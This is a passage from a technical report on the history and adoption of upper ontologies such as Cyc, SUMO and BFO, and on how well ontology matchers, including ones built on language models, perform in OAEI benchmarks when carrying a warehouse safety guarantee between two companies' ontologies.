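Cyc's licence was one reason for a second attempt. In *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology*, Niles and Pease objected that Cycorp had published only a small part of its ontology, and that outsiders had not reviewed the contents extensively. They described a new group within the engineering association IEEE that wanted a free, public standard. The group began as a mailing list in May 2000, soon had more than 150 subscribers, and became working group P1600.1 that December. Its members expected the standard to need between 1,000 and 2,500 terms, each with about ten defining statements.

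Niles and Pease built SUMO as a starting point for the group. They collected every unrestricted upper-level ontology they could find, along with published theories of time, holes, boundaries and processes, and translated them all into one logical language. By July 2001 the result had 654 terms and 2,351 assertions.

Combining the sources' content was harder than translating them into a common language. SUMO's developers added useful concepts that SUMO lacked and left out those that seemed too philosophical for engineers, such as "Mediating Entity", which covers anything that brings two other things into a relationship. Some differences between sources were superficial. One theory of parts and wholes may start from "part of", another from "overlaps" and a third from "is connected to", but each notion can be used to define the others, so the axioms translate easily.

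Partial overlaps caused the most trouble. The sources' notions of "class" and "set" behaved almost identically, and Niles and Pease eventually kept both. They could not keep both positions on whether objects extend through time, because the two contradict each other. After what they describe as heated debate on the mailing list, they made objects and processes separate categories, mainly because other theories they wanted to include assumed a distinct notion of object.

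This made them doubt that they could build the single, consistent and comprehensive ontology they wanted. "Perhaps it is unattainable", they wrote. If so, they liked the logician Chris Menzel's suggestion of putting SUMO at the top of a lattice, with optional theories below it, some of which contradict each other. A user would choose one path down through the lattice and get a consistent ontology, though it might not be consistent with another user's choice. Cyc had already reached a similar arrangement in a different way.

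According to Semy and colleagues, the IEEE group considered two other candidates, the top part of Cyc and the Information Flow Framework, a meta-ontology for relating and combining ontologies. The framework used category theory, as ARIA's project does two decades later. MITRE left the framework out of the evaluation because it was at an early stage and had no categories of its own to assess.

By 2004 SUMO had grown to about 1,000 concepts, or some 20,000 terms with its extensions to particular subjects, including government and the military. Its developers had linked it by hand to all 100,000 entries in WordNet, a large dictionary database. SUMO was free, as was the editing and reasoning software that came with it. Yet Semy and colleagues found no agreed standard and few proven implementations of any upper ontology. They thought even experienced engineers would find upper ontologies hard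 to use, because the documentation did little to explain how a choice in the upper ontology would affect a domain ontology built on it.

They also quote a more basic objection from Robert Colomb, an information systems researcher. Colomb argued that most of what organizations record is *institutional facts*, which are true because some institution has made them so, and that these vary enormously between institutions. For example, whether an electrician who signs in at reception counts as a BadgeHolder depends on company policy, which no upper ontology can supply. Supporters reply that an ontology can also encode the institutional background. That may be true, but then most of the work is encoding that background, and each company has to do its own.

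### The 2006 summit and the ISO standard

In March 2006, the designers of the main upper ontologies met in Gaithersburg, Maryland (Ontolog Forum, *UpperOntologySummit Meeting*, 2006). The organizers wanted these "custodians" to commit to a way of sharing knowledge between their ontologies, so that businesses would feel less uncertain about which to use.

Eight custodians of upper ontologies signed the joint statement reproduced in Ontolog Forum's *The UpperOntologySummit Joint Communiqué* (2006). They included Lenat for OpenCyc, Adam Pease for SUMO, Nicola Guarino for DOLCE, Barry Smith for BFO and Matthew West for ISO 15926. James Schoening, who chaired the IEEE group, was among its endorsers. The signatories wrote that there was not yet agreement on standard building blocks and that they expected several upper ontologies to remain for the foreseeable future. They promised to explain what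 the ontologies had in common and why they differed.

That promise was much less ambitious than the IEEE group's original aim, and the signatories kept it only in part, since the mapping of DOLCE to BFO was long delayed. The most thorough work on the question is a set of proofs from the Toronto group led by Michael Grüninger, who had also signed.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 21838, did follow, but it contains more than one ontology. Part 1 sets criteria that an upper ontology must meet. As *Foundational ontologies in action* explains, part 2 covers BFO, part 3 DOLCE, and part 4 TUpper, a newer ontology from Grüninger's group that draws its modules from existing international standards. The teams behind all three had a signatory at the 2006 summit. None of these parts covers SUMO or Cyc.

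ISO/IEC 21838 helps because each of its three ontologies comes in the same two formal languages, so software can load any of them and an engineer can look up exactly what each one asserts. But two companies can build on different ontologies from the standard and still disagree about whether a table is the same thing as its wood. A buyer who asks a supplier for an "ISO-standard upper ontology" could receive any of the three.

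### BFO in biomedicine

BFO, which has been in development since about 2002, is the best counterexample to all this. It serves as the upper ontology of the Open Biological and Biomedical Ontologies (OBO) Foundry, a collaboration whose members try to build ontologies that work together. The Industrial Ontologies Foundry, a similar body for manufacturing, also uses it.

The OBO Foundry recommends an upper ontology, and one of its central rules is that each term should be defined in exactly one ontology. Anyone else who needs the term should refer to it by its identifier, a web address unique to that term. If the rule worked perfectly, nobody would need to match terms, because two databases about the heart would both point to the same entry.

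Reuse works very well for some ontologies. *A Systematic Analysis of Term Reuse and Term Overlap across Biomedical Ontologies* (Kamdar, Tudorache and Musen, 2016) found that 74 other ontologies had together reused 95% of the terms in the Gene Ontology, which gives biologists common names for what genes do. Biologists have a strong reason to agree on these terms, because a laboratory that uses them can analyse its results together with those of other laboratories, which it could not do with labels of its own.

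Kamdar and colleagues also measured reuse across biomedicine as a whole. They took 377 ontologies from BioPortal, a public repository, as it stood in January 2015. The collection held 5.7 million terms and included 8 full members of the OBO Foundry and 105 candidates for membership. For each way of sharing a term, they grouped the entries that shared it and calculated:

Reuse = (entries in all groups − number of groups) ÷ total entries

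If three ontologies contain "heart" under the same identifier, one counts as the original and the other two as reuses. By this measure, 6.6% of entries were reuses. Entries also shared terms through explicit cross-references (6.0%) and through common concept numbers in the Unified Medical Language System, a US collection of medical vocabularies (8.4%). These three figures overlap, so they cannot be added together.

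The researchers then applied the same formula to entries whose names and synonyms suggested they meant the same thing. For example, "heart muscle", "cardiac muscle" and "myocardium" would form one group. This overlap was between 25% and 30%, several times the rate of reuse. In most ontologies, less than 5% of the terms came from elsewhere, and more than 250 of the 377 had no terms that were reused in another ontology.

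The overlap figure is an upper limit because the method treats a zebrafish's spleen and a frog's spleen as the same, along with some chemicals that share a formula but differ in structure. The data are also more than a decade old. But the gap is so wide that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal. An earlier study of the Foundry's own ontologies, which Kamdar and colleagues cite, found progress towards the rule of one definition per term and a rise in overlap.

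Some of the gap came from failed attempts at reuse. Developers had copied terms from old versions or typed identifiers in a form that did not match the original. BFO was among the worst affected, with 101 different identifiers in the collection for the 39 terms it had at the time. A reasoner treats two identifiers as separate classes unless someone declares them equivalent, so two teams could both build on BFO, use different identifiers, and get none of the inferences that a common upper ontology is meant to provide.

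After removing the pairs that developers had already linked, the researchers estimated the remaining overlap at 18% to 22%. Removing failed attempts at sharing as well lowered it to 13% to 17%. So about five percentage points of the overlap came from clerical mistakes by people who were trying to share. Better software could prevent most of those mistakes without settling any philosophical question.

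Ontologies that copy terms do not always build on them, either. In *An empirical analysis of ontology reuse in BioPortal*, Ochs, Perl and colleagues (2017) found that 197 of the 355 ontologies they examined reused content, but only 108, fewer than a third of the total, used the borrowed classes to model classes of their own.

Developers also tend to borrow an ontology's general terms. Kamdar and colleagues studied the logs of a tool for importing terms and found that most users took small groups of general terms and seldom the most specific ones. But safety specifications most need to share the specific terms. Companies A and B could easily share "object" and "process", but the proof depends on whether they also share "person within 2.5 metres of a moving vehicle", and developers usually write terms that specific for themselves.

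### What US agencies have agreed to

BFO's other major success is in US defence and intelligence. Adopters there use it with the Common Core Ontologies (CCO), a set of *mid-level* ontologies that extend BFO with terms such as agent and artifact. These terms are more specific than BFO's own but still useful in many subjects. CUBRC, a research company in Buffalo, New York, created CCO in 2010 with money from a US intelligence research agency, according to Gambini (2024), a writer for the University at Buffalo. Semy and colleagues predicted in 2004 that large fields such as the US military would develop mid-level ontologies within about five years. They were right about the type of ontology, though they had preferred DOLCE for the level above it.

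The official decision took much longer. *The DoD/IC Ontology Working Group* (Limbaugh, Rohr and colleagues, 2024) traces it to 2015 and 2016, when intelligence agencies set up a working group. The group drafted a recommendation for a common upper ontology and planned to look into BFO. Five people revived the effort in 2019 and extended it to the Department of Defense, and their mailing list later grew to more than 250 people. In April 2023 the chief data officials of the Department of Defense and the intelligence community formally recognized the group, and in early 2024 they adopted BFO and CCO as "baseline standards" for ontologies.

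Sources differ on how binding the agreement is. CUBRC's *Unifying Frameworks for Interoperable Data* says that the two councils of data officials direct the use of the baselines. Gambini quotes John Beverley, a Buffalo philosopher who works on the ontologies, as saying that the agreement directs agencies to use open standards. Daily Nous' *Department of Defense Adopts a Philosopher's Applied Ontology* also reports that the department directed all its agencies to use them. But Jensen's *The Common Core Ontologies* and the project's website use the milder word "endorsed".

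The working group's powers are limited. Its 2023 terms of reference provide for voluntary best practices and conformance tests, and let data staff choose among modelling approaches to suit local missions. In February 2024 Limbaugh and colleagues wrote that the group gives recommendations and does not try to dictate compliance. These accounts suggest that an agency building a formal ontology is now supposed to start from BFO and CCO, but they mention no penalty for an agency that doesn't, and no duty to convert old systems.

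There is less evidence of use than of endorsement. In slides from GSAW (2024), a conference on satellite ground systems, CCO's developers refer to hundreds of projects over 13 years. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, CUBRC names outside users including the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the University of Toulouse. This is substantial use by the standards of the field, but it does not show what share of defence systems conform, or how often two of them exchange data successfully because they conform.

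In March 2024, weeks after the baseline decision, the same department's data and AI office also circulated *Moving to a Canonical Controlled Vocabulary Model* (2024), a draft plan for a simpler approach built around a common data dictionary. The two approaches can coexist, since a dictionary entry may point to a class in an ontology, but many offices may find agreed plain-English definitions enough for their purposes.

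Those purposes are mostly search and data integration. Limbaugh and colleagues give the example of an analyst who searches for "fighter jet" and gets a report about a jet of water from a sewer, but nothing about an F-22. An ontology that lists the F-22 as a kind of fighter jet improves the results. If it omits another aircraft, the analyst misses a document, whereas a safety proof doesn't cover visitors if the model's class of people omits them. An ontology's success in search and data integration is therefore only weak evidence that it would be good enough for safety proofs.

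### The British attempt to choose

Britain's plans for a national digital twin, a network of connected computer models of the country's infrastructure, started from the same idea. The owners of water, energy and transport systems would map their data to a common *foundation data model* built on an upper ontology. The programme surveyed the available upper ontologies rather than starting with a favourite.

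The survey shows how much work an adopter has to do before choosing an ontology. The Construction Innovation Hub team had to build its own framework for comparing the candidates because all earlier lists of the relevant choices were incomplete. Some documents, typically ISO standards, were not publicly available. Most existing datasets were as unclear about their basic choices as the ontologies were, because their builders had often made different choices in different parts without noticing.

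The team also wanted to avoid commitments that would exclude systems nobody had thought of yet, so they favoured ontologies that assume few fundamental kinds of thing but let users define many others from them. This preference is sensible for data but has a drawback for a safety model, because an ontology that rules out very little also helps detect few mistakes.

The survey left the choice to a selection paper, planned for late 2020, which was to pick "one or more" upper ontologies as the core of the data model. So even a single national programme, with one sponsor and one subject, did not assume at the outset that one ontology would be enough.

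### Cost, incentives or disagreement

The usual explanations each account for a different part of this record: upper ontologies cost too much, they are too complex, nobody has enough reason to adopt them, and their designers have real disagreements.

The cost of building an upper ontology explains little about why so few organizations adopted SUMO or DOLCE. Both were free to use, and SUMO had more than 600 terms about a year after the IEEE mailing list opened. Cyc's 2,000 person-years of work went mostly into everyday knowledge far below the upper level, which is a warning for anyone who wants to share a complete world model.

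Restrictive licences probably held Cyc back. MITRE's first requirement was an open licence, and Cyc did not meet it. CCO allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Its development was closed for years, and Jensen reports that interest rose significantly after the developers made it public in 2017. However, other things also changed in those years, including the revival of the defence working group. SUMO shows that an open licence is not enough to ensure wide adoption.

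Complexity is a better supported explanation for why some upper ontologies spread less than others. Of the well-known ones, BFO is the smallest and has spread furthest, while Cyc is the largest and has spread least. This pattern could be a coincidence, since there are few cases and the projects also differed in licences and funding. But the MITRE evaluation and the classification test with BFO's own contributors both showed that even specialists find these categories hard to apply, and a small ontology gives them fewer ways to make mistakes.

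Disagreement about the nature of objects and time best explains why several upper ontologies remain. The IEEE group ran into it, the custodians acknowledged it in 2006, and ISO/IEC 21838 accommodates it. But it can't explain the low rate of reuse in biomedicine, where the duplicated terms are mostly ones like "heart muscle", which have little to do with those questions, and many of the developers already used BFO.

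Weak incentives are the more likely cause at those lower levels. An organization that adopts someone else's term has to find it and check that it fits up front, then keep up with later changes, while much of the benefit goes to whoever combines the data afterwards. Kamdar and colleagues observe that well-established terminologies, usually built by large organizations, generally do not borrow terms from others. Their owners already have users and would gain little. One exception is an effort by the owners of two major medical terminologies, ICD-11 and SNOMED CT, to define a common core so that hospitals can use both together in electronic health records.

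The successes fit this account. Biologists who use the Gene Ontology study the same subject and benefit directly from each other's labels. In US defence, one government pays for the systems on both sides of an exchange, so it gains from their compatibility whichever agency does the work. But we cannot separate the effect of a common subject or funder from the effect of persistent stewards using this evidence. Barry Smith has led BFO throughout. He and his colleagues, including a co-author from CUBRC, were already building ontologies for US Army intelligence a decade before the baseline decision (Smith, Malyuta and colleagues, 2013, *IAO-Intel*). The defence working group started from the OBO Foundry's principles, and experts from the Foundry helped to adapt them. To a large extent, one community carried the same approach from biomedicine to defence, so the two should not be counted as independent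 successes for a common upper ontology.

Companies A and B share a subject but no funder or steward, and they may be competitors. The warehouse's owner is better placed to get them to agree, because it bears the consequences if their models don't fit together and could make a common definition of "person" a condition of operating in the building.

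## Matching one organization's ontology to another's

If nobody requires companies A and B to adopt common definitions, each can keep its own ontology, and engineers can connect the two. A *correspondence* is a claim that a term in one ontology is equivalent to, broader than or narrower than a term in another. A *mapping* is a set of correspondences between two ontologies. Programs called *matchers* propose mappings. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), a collaboration between research groups, has compared matchers on common tests since 2004.

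### How a matcher works

Two of OAEI's test ontologies describe mouse anatomy, with 2,744 classes, and human anatomy, with 3,304. That gives about nine million possible pairs, so a matcher needs a fast way to discard almost all of them. It usually starts by putting every name and synonym into a standard form and looking for identical or similar strings. Newer systems also compute an *embedding* for each name, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. B's "LiftTruck" looks little like A's "Forklift", but a list of synonyms or an embedding would let the matcher pair them.

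Next, the matcher compares the candidates' neighbours. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the mouse ontology has "alveolus epithelium" as a kind of "lung epithelium", and the human one has "Alveolar_Epithelium" as a kind of "Epithelium". The parent classes are closely related, which supports the match. Neighbours can also count against a match. If A's ontology has "Dock" as a kind of Place where lorries unload, and B's has it as a kind of Equipment where vehicles recharge, the identical names are misleading.

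Some matchers then use a reasoner to remove correspondences that conflict. Suppose a matcher has paired A's Dock with B's and A's Equipment with B's. In the merged ontology, every Dock would have to be both a Place and a piece of Equipment. If A has an axiom that nothing is both, the class Dock can have no members. This *consistency violation* shows that at least one of the correspondences is wrong, so the matcher drops the one with the lower score. But the reasoner would not flag a pairing of Person with BadgeHolder, because that pairing contradicts no axiom on either side.

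The last step is human review. Nobody can check nine million pairs, but LogMap, a long-established matcher, can pick out the doubtful cases so that reviewers check only those. For the two anatomy ontologies, Lushnei and colleagues counted 259 doubtful correspondences, of which 165 were correct.

### Precision, recall and F-measure

To score a matcher, OAEI compares its output with a *reference mapping*, a list of correspondences that the organizers treat as correct. There are three standard measures:

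Precision = correct correspondences in the output ÷ all correspondences in the output

Recall = correct correspondences in the output ÷ all correspondences in the reference

F-measure = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F-measure always lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a matcher can't get a high score by proposing every possible pair or only the few obvious ones.

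Suppose that experts from A and B agree on five equivalences, with A's term first:

- Aisle = Aisle
- Pallet = Pallet
- Forklift = LiftTruck
- Strike = Collision
- Supervisor = ShiftLead

A matcher proposes the first three of the five correspondences in the reference and adds an incorrect one, Person = BadgeHolder. Three of its four correspondences are correct, so precision is 0.75. It found three of the five in the reference, so recall is 0.6. The F-measure is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.67.

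### Anatomy and conferences

The results below come from the 2025 campaign, in which twenty matchers took part (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, 2025). The OAEI scheduled the next results for 30 September 2026 and announced a new test on defence, intelligence and security ontologies (*2026 Campaign*, 2026).

Matcha was the best matcher on the anatomy task, with a precision of 0.951, a recall of 0.931 and an F-measure of 0.941. This is a good result, though the task is easier than it looks. A baseline program that pairs only identical names reached an F-measure of 0.766. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) explains that people had already harmonized the two ontologies by hand, which left many matches that simple string comparison can find. Matcha also found 82% of the correspondences whose names differ, some of which take medical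 knowledge to recognize.

The conference test uses much smaller ontologies but is considerably harder. Its seven ontologies cover the organization of academic conferences, with terms such as Paper, Reviewer and Session. OAEI matches every pair, for 21 tasks, and calculates each system's score from the total correct, wrong and missing correspondences. ALIN came first with an F-measure of only 0.65. LogMap fell from 0.881 on anatomy to 0.64, and Matcha fell to 0.63.

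The baseline program's scores show part of the reason. Identical names almost always mean the same thing in the anatomy ontologies, where the baseline's precision was 0.997 and its recall 0.62. On the conference ontologies, its precision was 0.76 and its recall 0.41. About a quarter of the identical names there were false matches according to the reference, and most of the correct matches had different names. Companies A and B have never harmonized their ontologies, so the conference figures are probably the better guide for them.

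Progress on the older tests has been slow, and Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues describe a "performance plateau" among existing methods for matching classes and relations. Individual matchers still improve, though. ALIN's F-measure on the anatomy test, for example, rose from 0.851 to 0.912 in a year.

### When the structure differs

Different names are a fairly mild problem, since synonyms often bridge them. It is much harder when designers have divided up the subject in different ways. One conference ontology might have a class AcceptedPaper, while another has only the classes Paper and Acceptance and a relation *hasDecision*. The two agree about which papers are accepted, but no single term in the second is equivalent to AcceptedPaper. The correct answer is a *complex correspondence*, which combines several terms:

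AcceptedPaper = Paper that *hasDecision* some Acceptance

In the warehouse, A's ontology might have no class for badge holders but include a class Badge and a relation *wears*. B's BadgeHolder is then equivalent to "Person that *wears* some Badge". A matcher that pairs single terms can't express this. It has to leave BadgeHolder unmatched or pair it with the nearest single term, probably Person. Pairing it with Person loses the badge condition, which B's safety guarantee depends on.

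Structural differences also weaken the evidence for simple matches. If organization A groups its vehicles by what they carry and organization B groups them by how they navigate, their classes for the same forklift will have different parents and siblings. A matcher that compares neighbouring classes may then reject the correct pair.

Matchers rely heavily on names. One of OAEI's tests in 2025 used medical records, each of which links drugs and genetic factors to their effects on patients. The records have no names, so a matcher has to compare what they link. The matcher LogMap proposed no matches between them. When the organizers gave the records names, LogMap proposed matches, but changing what the records linked didn't change the result. Another matcher, Matcha, could use the links in trials with two records, but it ran out of memory on the real task.

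A test on the circular economy, which concerns the reuse of materials and products, had a similar result. The best F-measure was 0.646, with a precision of 0.5. All four matchers produced false matches between terms that shared a word, and Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues conclude that string matching can mislead.

### Complex correspondences and other relations

OAEI also tests complex correspondences directly. Matcha was the only participant on the main conference set in 2025, and none of its complex correspondences was correct. This was partly a notation problem, because some of Matcha's answers combined a class directly with a relation, which the exchange format does not allow.

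Newer scoring methods give credit for partial resemblance. One of them turns each correspondence into a graph and counts the edits needed to make it match the reference. Matcha's F-measure under this method was between 0.40 and 0.59 on three pairs of conference ontologies, but it scored zero on all three under a similar method based on trees. Partial credit helps developers improve a matcher, but a correspondence that is only close may be useless in a specification. For example, "paper with a decision" closely resembles "paper with an acceptance" but also includes every rejected paper.

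Relations between single terms are simpler, but matchers still do badly on all of them except equivalence. A new track in 2025 also tested matchers on broader, narrower and overlapping classes. Half of its ten datasets came from industrial standards for classifying products, which divide up the same goods in very different ways. For two of these standards, eClass and UNSPSC, the reference contains 329 equivalences, 1,884 broader or narrower pairs and 55,573 overlaps. A matcher that proposes mainly equivalences will miss nearly all of these relations, and no matcher's F-measure on this dataset was above 0.003.

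The best average F-measure on the five industrial datasets was 0.09. Most of that came from one pair of standards in which nearly two thirds of the correspondences are equivalences. On the other five datasets, which cover subjects such as diseases, groceries and literature, the best average was 0.31. The industrial average rose only to 0.13 under a more lenient score that gives credit when the classes in a proposed match share some of the right subclasses.

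These results matter for the warehouse because few safety-relevant terms are likely to match exactly. For example, BadgeHolder is narrower than Person, and it only partly overlaps with Employee if some contractors wear badges and some employees forget theirs.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Human review looks like the obvious remedy, and OAEI has a test for it. A program plays the reviewer and answers each question from the reference mapping, but gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate. ALIN and LogMap took part in 2025, with these F-measures:

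| Reviewer | ALIN, conference | LogMap, conference | ALIN, anatomy | LogMap, anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.686 | 0.913 | 0.880 |
| Always right | 0.790 | 0.723 | 0.932 | 0.912 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.887 | 0.881 |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.574 | 0.680 | 0.865 | 0.873 |

(The conference figures without a reviewer differ slightly from those above because this test uses another version of the reference.)

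A perfect reviewer helps everywhere, and helps ALIN most on the conference data. But on that data, ALIN does worse with a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time than with no reviewer, and at a 30% error rate its score drops to 0.574. On anatomy, where ALIN does well without help, even a 10% error rate makes it slightly worse.

The damage is so large because most of the correspondences that ALIN submits for review are wrong. On the conference data, it submitted an average of 523 to the reviewer with a 30% error rate, and the published figures imply that only about 61 were correct. The reviewer approves 70% of the correct ones, or about 43, but also 30% of the 462 wrong ones, or about 139. Fewer than a quarter of the approved correspondences are therefore correct.

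LogMap is less sensitive than ALIN to reviewer errors on the conference data. It submits fewer than half as many correspondences for review there, and it uses the answers only to filter existing candidates, while ALIN can also add new ones during the review. The drawback of this approach is that LogMap improves less on the same data when the reviewer is always right.

The simulated reviewer makes mistakes at random. Real reviewers can read the documentation or call the other company, but their mistakes are likely to fall on the hard cases, and two reviewers may make the same one. For example, an engineer from A and an engineer from B could both approve Person = BadgeHolder because everyone they have met in the building wears a badge. An error rate of 20% or 30% is also plausible, since BFO's own contributors agreed with their majority's classification only 69% of the time, though on a different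 task.

People can also help before the matching starts by mapping part of the two ontologies themselves. On five pairs of biomedical ontologies, OAEI gave matchers the option of learning from 30% of the reference mapping. With this data, the neural system BioGITOM improved its F-measure by 0.13 to 0.16 on every pair. BERTMap, another learning system, clearly improved on only one, so the benefit depends on the matcher.

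### Matchers built on language models

A language model can do the reviewer's job. Lushnei and colleagues tried this with LogMap in a system called LogMapLLM. For each doubtful correspondence, they gave the model the two names and their parent classes, with synonyms in some versions, and asked whether the names mean the same thing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. Over nine anatomical and biomedical tasks, it accepted an average of 82% of the correct correspondences and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. LogMap's own automatic decisions on the same cases were little better than chance.

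The effect on the final mapping was small because most correspondences never reach the language model. Average precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851, recall fell slightly, and the F-measure rose from 0.737 to 0.749. LogMap achieves roughly the same results with a simulated reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time. All the experiments together cost less than $50. LogMapLLM came second out of ten on OAEI's biomedical track in 2025. For safety purposes, though, the most important result may be that the model accepted 27% of the wrong correspondences.

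Agent-OM uses language models throughout the process. It compares names, descriptions and structure separately, combines the three rankings, and then has the model check the leading candidates in both directions (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025, *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025*). With the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, it came second on anatomy with 0.92 and fourth on the conference data with 0.61. On the large biomedical tasks, the team used the small open model Llama 3 8B to save money, and the results were poor. On one of these tasks, Agent-OM's F-measure was 0.21, compared with 0.78 for the best matcher. Qiang and colleagues recommend adding human validation when a mapping has to be precise.

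Two systems from 2026 show the same gap between easy and hard cases. One of them, *Open Ontologies* (Rovai, 2026), gives each term at most one partner and chooses the partners by *stable matching*, so that no two terms would both score higher with each other than with their assigned partners. This rule raised the F-measure on the anatomy data from 0.728 to 0.832, while changing the weights of the kinds of evidence made almost no difference. The same method scored only 0.438 on the conference data.

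Rovai also measured how well a language model answered questions about an ontology. The model scored 0.431 with no file, 0.323 when it read the raw ontology file, and 0.717 when it could query the ontology through structured tools. A company that pastes its ontology into a chatbot may therefore get worse answers than if the chatbot had relied on general knowledge.

*AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a more realistic task. For each term, the system has to find the exact equivalent in the other ontology or, if there is none, the closest broader term, without being told which to look for. The researchers created cases with no equivalent by deleting the equivalent class from the target ontology, which made its parent the right answer. The task is much like A's search for a counterpart to BadgeHolder.

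AgentMap used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. On four pairs of ontologies, it gave the right answer for 75% to 98% of the terms that had an equivalent, but for only 17% to 51% of those that had just a broader term. Even when the researchers told the system which relation to look for, it found 28% to 56% of the broader terms. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with larger open models changed little. A step-by-step search up the target ontology's hierarchy helped most. Without it, accuracy on broader terms fell by more than half on the one pair where the researchers tested this.

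This scoring accepts only the closest broader term. If that term for BadgeHolder is Person, then "physical object" counts as a mistake, although every badge holder is a physical object. So a low score does not mean that most of the answers were false. But one of AgentMap's rules would be a bad choice for safety work. If the language model finds only a broader counterpart for a term, but another class in the target ontology has the same name or a synonym, the system declares the term and that class equivalent. This match would then override the model's output where it had detected a difference in meaning.

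Benchmark scores may also overstate how well these systems do on private ontologies, because OAEI's ontologies and most of its reference mappings are public and may have been in a language model's training data. Lushnei and colleagues checked for this by giving a model only the identifiers of two terms and asking whether the terms were equivalent. Its answers were no better than guessing, so it had probably not memorized the list of identifier pairs, though it could still have learned the same matches from medical texts. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), a paper on comparing formal versions of laws, describes a 2024 test in which Macilenti and colleagues took a prompting method that had worked on OAEI's data and applied it to a larger, unpublished mapping. The method lost most of its accuracy, which they attributed to the greater number of candidates and the presence of broader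 and narrower terms.

None of these tests used a leading model from late 2026. Such a model would probably do better, especially at finding broader terms and writing complex correspondences in the right format. But it still could not recover information that neither ontology contains, such as whether B's BadgeHolder includes a visitor with a temporary pass. If B's engineers never wrote that down, a model or a human reviewer would have to guess unless someone asked the engineers.

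### Matching through an upper ontology

An upper ontology might help with this kind of matching even if neither company builds on it. Mascardi, Locoro and Rosso (2010) tested the idea in *Automatic Ontology Matching Via Upper Ontologies*, using OpenCyc, DOLCE and a restricted version of SUMO. Their programs used the upper ontology as a bridge, on the assumption that if a term from each ontology matches the same upper-ontology concept, the two terms probably match each other. A structural version also took hierarchy into account.

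The results depended on the size of the upper ontology used as a bridge. With OpenCyc or SUMO, the structural method found significantly more of the correct correspondences than direct matching, at the same precision. The simpler method improved precision without changing recall. A third method, which pooled the structural results with and without an upper ontology, improved recall with all three upper ontologies but did not change the F-measure, so it must have lost some precision.

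OpenCyc and SUMO contain thousands of everyday terms, whereas DOLCE has mainly abstract categories. This suggests that the benefit comes more from the extra vocabulary than from careful analysis of objects and processes. If so, a large ontology of the subject should also work as a bridge, and a variant of LogMap uses ontologies from the BioPortal repository this way. On OAEI's 2025 anatomy test, the variant's recall was 0.911, compared with 0.848 for ordinary LogMap. Its precision was lower (0.885 versus 0.917), but its F-measure was higher (0.898 versus 0.881).

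A large shared vocabulary of warehouse terms would therefore help Companies A and B match their ontologies more than a small upper ontology such as BFO would. Language models have also reduced the need for a bridge since 2010, because they can supply many of the synonyms that Mascardi and colleagues had to look up in OpenCyc.

### What a safety engineer needs to know

The F-measure treats all correspondences as equally important. In the example above, the matcher scored 0.67 with one serious error, Person = BadgeHolder. Suppose a second matcher proposes the same three correct correspondences, but its fourth is LoadingBay = LoadingBayDoor. It also scores 0.67, though its mistake might cause errors in an inventory, while Person = BadgeHolder would lead A to believe that B's certificate protects visitors.

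Missing correspondences are often less dangerous if someone notices them, because A then knows that it has no counterpart for a term and must do its own verification. If no one notices that the matcher found no counterpart in A's model for a class of hazard in B's, A's specification may leave that hazard out.

OAEI also publishes the F0.5-measure, a variant of the F-measure that gives more weight to precision, and it changes the ranking on the conference data. ALIN wins by the ordinary F-measure but scores 0.63 on this one, behind LogMap and Matcha (both 0.71) and a baseline that only compares spellings (0.66). LogMap or Matcha is therefore a better choice than ALIN for an engineer who worries most about false correspondences.

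When a specification uses many terms, even a high-precision matcher will probably get at least one correspondence wrong. Matcha's anatomy mapping has a precision of 0.951, so if errors are independent, the chance that 20 correspondences are all correct is about 0.37. At ALIN's conference precision of 0.62, it is less than one in ten thousand. Real errors are not independent, and basic terms may be easier to match than average. Still, engineers would have to check every correspondence that a safety claim uses, which is feasible for 20 terms but not for thousands.

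A matcher's confidence scores are an unreliable guide to which correspondences need checking. In the circular economy test, every correspondence that Matcha gave its highest score was wrong. Several matchers run on the conference data, including ALIN and Agent-OM, gave every correspondence a confidence of 1.0.

The reference mapping itself may also be wrong. For the conference data, OAEI (2025) describes three versions of the reference, two of them revised to remove logical problems. It also has a version based on a vote, in which a group of people judged each correspondence in the original. Almost nobody agreed with some of the correspondences. When OAEI removed those with less than half the votes, the recall of one matcher, LSMatch, rose from 0.42 to 0.53 and its F-measure from 0.57 to 0.66, although its output did not change. The voters could not add correspondences missing from the original,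 and Qiang and colleagues say that some of OAEI's references do have such gaps.

For its new defence and security test, OAEI (2026) supplies expert-validated reference alignments, which it calls "silver-standard", both with and without logical repairs. One part of the test also lets a matcher report that a term has no counterpart, which is often what a safety engineer most needs to know.

Companies A and B would start without a reference, but they could estimate the precision of their mapping by having experts check a random sample. If 100 randomly chosen correspondences are all correct, the companies can be about 95% confident that at least 97% of the whole mapping is correct. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the sample can't include missing correspondences. To find those, someone who knows both warehouse models has to go through B's terms one by one and ask what each should have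 matched in A's.

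## Carrying a safety guarantee across a mapping

Suppose companies A and B have matched their ontologies, and engineers have checked every correspondence they intend to use. A now wants to use the mapping to translate B's certificate, so that what B proved about badge holders becomes a statement about people. Because B's proof depends on B's assumptions, A also has to check whether those assumptions are still true after translation.

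### Translating a proof

Logicians call a translation that preserves proofs an *interpretation*. To interpret B's theory (its vocabulary and axioms) in A's, an engineer chooses a formula in A's vocabulary for each of B's terms, and uses these formulas to translate whole sentences. If τ(φ) is the translation of a sentence φ, then τ is an interpretation when:

for every axiom φ of B, A's axioms prove τ(φ)

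It follows that:

if B's axioms prove φ, then A's axioms prove τ(φ)

This works because A can translate B's proof line by line. Each line is either a translated axiom, which A can prove, or a consequence of earlier lines.

Suppose B's proof uses an axiom about radio badges:

BadgeHolder(x) and Within10m(x) → Detected(x)

From this and some facts about braking, B derives its safety theorem:

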